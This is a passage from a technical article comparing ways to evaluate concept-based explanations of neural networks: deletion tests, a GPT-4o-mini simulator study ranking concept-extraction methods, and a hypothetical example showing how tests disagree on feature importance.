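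Part of the drop in the early layers came from a few concepts that were active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent the average activation, which every reconstruction needs. Deleting them may disrupt the network without removing anything a person would call a concept. When the researchers left these concepts in place, the sharp drop disappeared, but the researchers' contribution scores still did best.

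The other two measures, the gradient and the Sobol index, were at a disadvantage. The gradient ignores how much of a concept is present, so with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts to rank, it can place one that is absent from the picture near the top. Deleting an absent concept changes nothing. The Sobol index needs many random masks. CRAFT used 32 sampling designs for its few concepts per class, but the researchers could use only 4 here, because even that took more than 32,000 runs of the network per picture. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out would have been stronger competitors, because they estimate a concept's contribution and not just its slope.

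The plain gradient here is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, so the test suggests that this sensitivity poorly predicts what happens when a concept disappears from a single picture. The test doesn't cover TCAV scores for whole classes.

### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

Poché and colleagues judge explanations by how useful they are for prediction. A simulator reads an explanation of a text classifier and guesses the classifier's output for new texts. Its score is the share of correct guesses. They use a large language model as the simulator because a comparison of this size would need too many human participants.

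The simulator first gets a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may then get example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without concept scores for each text. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts without any explanations, since their concept scores could reveal the answer. The 78-person study of zebra pictures did not have this safeguard.

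The researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, covering four datasets and five versions of the classifiers. They ranked the ways of finding concepts by how often each beat the others in the same setting:

| Way of finding concepts | Rank |
|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 (tied) |
| Independent component analysis | 2 (tied) |
| Individual neurons as concepts | 4 |
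| No explanation | 5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 7 |

Explanations based on PCA and SVD were thus less useful overall than no explanation. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models as simulators, NMF again came first with all three, but this time PCA ranked above no explanation.

The ranking is quite different from one based on reconstruction. Few methods reconstruct activations better than PCA, but its concepts didn't help the simulator much. Poché and colleagues suggest that PCA and SVD put information about all the texts into a few dimensions, whereas NMF and sparse autoencoders use only a few concepts for each text. A direction that combines many topics can preserve the information the classifier needs but be hard to describe in words.

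The explanations clearly helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by writing "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts itself without using the concepts. With hidden names, a concept described by words such as "hospital" could help by revealing which profession Class_0 is, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the classes mean instead of how the classifier decides.

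This test can't rank importance scores, because every method used gradient times input. It also doesn't include TCAV, since an algorithm found all the concepts. The researchers acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the way language models do.

### One model under four tests

Suppose a model gives a nurse a risk score of 1 in the emergency department and 0 elsewhere, and ignores everything else. Half the nurses are men. Gender influences where nurses work, so that 80% of the men and 40% of the women are in the emergency department. Whether gender is "important" to this model depends on the test:

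| Test | Result for gender |
|---|---|
| Change gender but keep the department | no change in the score |
| Change gender and let the department follow | the average score changes by 0.4 |
| Delete gender from the activation without affecting the department | no change in the score |
| Predict the score from gender alone | right 70% of the time, against 60% without it |

Gender should get a score of zero if the question is what the model uses. An employer who wants to know how the scores would change if more men became nurses needs the figure of 0.4 per nurse, which includes the change of department. *LIBERTy* includes such changes in its definition of an effect, whereas the causal concept effect described earlier keeps the department fixed. An explanation that correctly reports that the model ignores gender would therefore lose points on the benchmark. This may not matter much in practice,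 because matching by predicted concepts is also meant to keep the department fixed and still scored well.

A score has an advantage on any test that resembles its own calculation, as leave-one-out does when the test is a single deletion. ConceptSHAP's calculation resembles the prediction test, so it would give gender some credit if gender were the only concept listed. TCAV would do perfectly on a test that moves the activation a tiny step along the CAV and records whether the logit rises, but this would only confirm that its derivatives were calculated correctly.

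Researchers can reduce this advantage by deciding in advance which feature determines the training labels, as BARS and BAM do. But a network doesn't always learn what one would expect from its training data. At 0% noise in the caption experiment, every caption was correct, but the network still relied more on the cab in the image than on the word "cab".
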